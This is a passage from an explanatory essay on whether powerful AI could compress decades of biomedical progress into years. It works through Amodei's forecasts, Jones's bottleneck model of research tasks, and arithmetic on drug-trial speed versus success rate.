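Skipping a trial might bring rentosertib to patients a year or more sooner. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts a much larger speedup, with biology and medicine making as much progress in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives as people alone would have made in 50 to 100 years. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies.

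### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists call the extra output from adding a little more of one input, while the others stay the same, its *marginal return*. In Amodei's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He suggests asking the same question about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a particular task, and how soon? He lists five things that can limit the benefit:

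- Cells, animals and people respond at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- The necessary data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence might help them mainly by getting a bigger particle accelerator built sooner.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than people do.
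- Laws, habits and governments restrict what people can do, and Amodei assumes that a well-designed AI would not break laws or harm people to get results.
- The laws of physics set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

He thinks the main limits in biology are slow experiments, poor data and complexity, with legal and social constraints becoming important once trials in people begin. He accepts most of the obstacles that sceptics point to, but he expects many to weaken over time and considers only the laws of physics permanent. At first, a very intelligent system would spend much of its time waiting for results. Later, it might invent an experiment on cells that replaces one on animals, or help a government simplify its rules for trials.

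### Why Amodei expects a century of progress in a decade

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most are tools or methods, such as CRISPR gene editing, better microscopes and mRNA vaccines. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and that most other progress in medicine would follow.

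Amodei gives several reasons for thinking that a lack of talent is what limits these discoveries. The same few researchers often make more than one, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the projects were small and neglected, so a huge budget was not essential. Some discoveries also came much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, he says, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

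The CRISPR example is weaker than it sounds. In 1987, biologists had noticed only a strange repeated pattern in the DNA of a bacterium. In 2005, they found that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and proposed that the pattern was part of an immune system. They confirmed this by experiment in 2007, and in 2012 they showed that the system could cut DNA at a place they had chosen. A superintelligence might well have shortened the last few years of this work. But in 1987 biologists had read the DNA of very few viruses, so it would have had little to compare with the DNA between the repeats.

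Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and each experiment takes a minimum time. If a treatment needs five rounds of six-month animal experiments, they will take two and a half years, however many copies of the AI work on them. He is more open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, since many projects could run at the same time.

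Turning a new tool into a treatment also takes time. Regulators approved the first CRISPR therapy, for inherited blood disorders, in late 2023, about 11 years after biologists showed they could choose where CRISPR cuts DNA. At that pace, a tenfold increase in discoveries would bring few extra treatments within a decade, so Amodei's forecast also depends on much faster development and trials. He concedes that if researchers doubled the human lifespan within that decade, they might not yet know they had.

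### Jones's model of bottlenecks

The economist Benjamin Jones took up Amodei's question and built a mathematical model to answer it. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks, some of which people do and some of which machines do. The rate of progress on an outcome, such as survival from a certain cancer, is proportional to

[average of *r*^*θ* over all tasks]^(1/*θ*),

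where ^ means "to the power of", *r* is the amount of work completed on each task, and *θ* (theta) describes how strongly the tasks hold each other back. If *θ* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and excellent work on one task makes up for poor work on another. If *θ* is below zero, the weakest tasks matter most.

Jones's main example uses a *θ* of −1, which gives a kind of average called the *harmonic mean*. Suppose that a project has two equally important tasks and a score of 1 on each. If AI becomes infinitely good at one of them, the ordinary average becomes infinite, but the harmonic mean rises only to

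2 ÷ (1/1 + 1/∞) = 2.

In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) applied this to cancer. If AI did half of the research tasks perfectly, instantly and for free, progress would only double. The full model gives a somewhat larger gain, because researchers can spend the money they save on the other half of the tasks. If they get twice as much of that work done, progress becomes four times as fast.

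For a *θ* of −1, Jones's formula for how many times faster progress becomes is

speed-up = 1 ÷ [*s*(1 − *ρ*(1 − *γ*)) ÷ (*γ*√*λ*) + *ρ*(1 − *s*)]².

The symbols mean:

- *γ* (gamma) is the share of research tasks that machines already do, including equipment such as microscopes.
- *ρ* (rho) is the share of today's human tasks that people would still do after AI improves.
- *λ* (lambda) is how many times more productive the machines become.
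- *s* is the share of research spending that now goes on things other than staff.

If machines become infinitely productive, the part of the formula containing *λ* disappears and the speed-up is 1 ÷ [*ρ*(1 − *s*)]². Jones sets *s* at one-third, because staff account for about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries. The table shows the results, including a case where AI improves only half of the work machines do.

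| Tasks at which machines become infinitely productive | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks machines already do | 1.44 times |
| All of the tasks machines already do | 2.25 times |
| All of those and a quarter of today's human tasks | 4 times |
| All of those and half of today's human tasks | 9 times |
| All of those and 90% of today's human tasks | 225 times |

In this model, the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, even if it does them infinitely well. If it takes over 80%, machines need to become only about ten times as productive for the same speed-up.

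Jones doesn't estimate these quantities for medicine. He expects drug development to accelerate only modestly, because experiments make up so much of the work, and he expects far larger gains in mathematics and software. The mathematical results of 2026 fit that contrast. He considers AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a huge achievement, but he thinks it will not make the discovery of cancer drugs ten times faster. Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon* gives the example of a breast tumour, which releases proteins that prepare other organs for the cancer's arrival. Knowing the shape of every protein would not explain why they have this effect.

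Jones points out that health has its own bottlenecks, because a person can't survive unless many organs keep working. If four diseases each caused a quarter of deaths and the risk of dying were the same at every age, curing one disease would raise life expectancy by a third, and curing three would quadruple it. Real gains would be smaller because the risk of dying rises steeply with age.

The exact speed-ups deserve little confidence. Jones takes −1 as a typical *θ* from a study that estimated it in hundreds of fields of science and technology. That study examined how the people in a team affect its results, not what happens when machines improve. If machines became infinitely productive and took over half of the human tasks, the speed-up would be 27 times with a *θ* of −0.5, but at most three times if the tasks held each other back as strongly as possible.

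The model also measures progress per dollar and leaves out the time spent waiting for results. More money can pay for more trials, but it can't make a trial with five years of follow-up finish in one year.

### Speed and yield

Suppose that a drug takes four years to discover and eight years to get through trials and review. Even if AI made discovery instant, the total would fall only from 12 years to eight, so the drug would arrive

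12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 times as fast.

Making discovery ten times faster would achieve most of this. The total would fall to 8.4 years, so the drug would arrive 1.43 times as fast.

Suppose 100 drugs enter trials each year and 10% of them succeed, which gives 10 new drugs. If a superintelligence chose drugs so well that 40% succeeded, the same number of trials would yield 40 new drugs, four times as many, even if each trial took as long as before.

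Speed is how soon a particular drug arrives, and yield is how many working drugs come out of a given number of trials. The claim that AI cannot hurry a trial is about speed, while the claim that AI will choose better drugs is usually about yield, so both could be right. Narasimhan's forecasts imply a modest 1.5-fold gain in each, with development time falling from 12 years to eight and the success rate rising from 8% to 12%.

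The next table varies these assumptions. Every row except the first assumes that discovery becomes instant today. Drugs already in trials carry on as before and supply ten approvals a year for the next eight years. The last column includes these approvals.

| Change | Years to develop a drug | New drugs per year in the long run | New drugs in the first ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 | 100 |
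| Instant discovery only | 8 | 10 | 100 |
| Trials take four years | 4 | 10 | 140 |
| Trials take one year | 1 | 10 | 170 |
| 40% of drugs succeed | 8 | 40 | 160 |
| Four times as many trials | 8 | 40 | 160 |
| 40% succeed and trials take four years | 4 | 40 | 320 |
| 40% succeed and trials take one year | 1 | 40 | 440 |
| 40% succeed, trials take one year and there are four times as many | 1 | 160 | 1,520 |

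Instant discovery adds no drugs in this example, because hospitals still start only 100 trials a year. Patients would get the same number of drugs, though more up-to-date ones. Instant discovery would add drugs if companies were short of candidates and hospitals had room for more trials.

In the long run, the number of new drugs depends on the success rate and the number of trials. Trial length matters only if shorter trials free enough staff, money and patients to start more. Over the first decade, however, trial length matters a great deal. Cutting trials from eight years to one raises the number of new drugs from 160 to 440 with a 40% success rate, but only from 100 to 170 if the success rate does not improve.

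Amodei's prediction that several major diseases will be relics of the past within a decade can therefore come true only if yield rises greatly and trials become much shorter. His assumption that developing a drug could take about a year from start to finish matters far more for that prediction than for what medicine might achieve by 2060.

Raising the success rate from 10% to 100% would multiply the number of successes by ten, and any further gain would require more trials. The number of trials has no such ceiling, but running four times as many would require four times as many patients unless each trial became smaller.

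Even a 40% success rate would be a big improvement over 10%. Drugs with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as others, which would raise the rate only to 26%. In Scannell and Bosley's model of drug discovery, a company that keeps the best candidate in every thousand would have to improve the predictive validity of its laboratory test from about 0.33 to 0.63 to get from 10% to 40%. Early phase 2 results for AI-discovered drugs show little sign of such an improvement.

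For patients waiting for the first effective treatment for a disease, a higher success rate also means a shorter wait. If researchers test one drug at a time and each has a 10% chance of working, they will need ten attempts on average. At eight years per attempt, that takes 80 years, though in practice failed attempts often end sooner. With a 40% chance, the average falls to 2.5 attempts, or 20 years. If each attempt also took one year instead of eight, the average wait would be two and a half years.

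Companies can also test several drugs at once. To have a 90% chance that at least one works, they need 22 drugs if each has a 10% chance of working, but only five if each has a 40% chance. This assumes that the drugs succeed or fail independently. If lowering Lp(a) in middle age does not prevent heart attacks, for instance, all 22 drugs would fail if they relied on lowering it.

### Where these calculations could go wrong

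Both Jones's model and the 12-year example divide research into separate tasks, but better work on one task can shrink another. For example, a more effective drug can be tested in a smaller, cheaper and perhaps quicker trial. Jones notes that new tools can also create new tasks for people, and someone may have to check an AI's work carefully if a single mistake would ruin the project.

Researchers can also redesign the steps that slow them down. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei from Asimov Press, McCarty says many of the limits in biology are physical, not computational, and suggests ways to loosen them. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week, partly because researchers grow the DNA inside *E. coli* bacteria, which divide every 20 minutes at best. Using a salt marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes might save a day or two. McCarty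 also wants cheaper DNA. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to about 10 cents, but it has not fallen since 2020.

McCarty doubts that automation will remove the delays soon, because even common experiments often go wrong. One laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical from a rubber gasket was spoiling its results. A robot would have needed to notice an unexpected oily film.

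Some readers think even Amodei is too cautious. In a forum discussion titled *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one objected that he seems to imagine AI systems only slightly smarter than the best people, when later ones could be far smarter and more numerous. Amodei does expect AI to help build better AI, but he thinks the effect will be smaller than many people imagine, because other things will limit progress by then. Another reader asked how anyone could be confident that there is no way around these limits, when AI could put more thought into them than civilisation has ever put into any subject.

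That is a good reason not to treat today's list of tasks as permanent. In Jones's model, a laboratory where robots did 90% of the human work would be in the last row of the table, not the first. But being unable to rule out a shortcut is weak evidence that one exists, or that anyone will find it within ten years. For slow diseases, the most obvious shortcut is a better surrogate endpoint, but researchers need slow trials to check whether it is reliable.

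Jones also assumes a fixed research budget. In his model, ten times as much money initially produces ten times as much progress, so a world that AI had made much richer could move faster than his table suggests. But each advance may make the next one harder, as Eroom's law suggests has happened with drugs. Jones allows for this possibility, in which case a sudden improvement in AI would speed up progress more at first than later. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a similar puzzle in the wider economy, which has added a great many researchers without the faster growth that economic models usually predict.

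Past success rates may also be a poor guide. The 10% in the example reflects the drugs people chose and the diseases they decided to work on. A superintelligence might choose better drugs, or it might take on harder diseases and fail just as often.

A higher success rate does not always mean more drugs. Suppose a company plans to test 100 drugs, of which ten would work. It uses AI to drop the 60 least promising, including two that would have worked. Eight of the remaining 40 succeed, so the success rate doubles to 20%, but patients get two fewer drugs. They would get more drugs than under the original plan only if the company used the money it saved to test others as promising as those 40.
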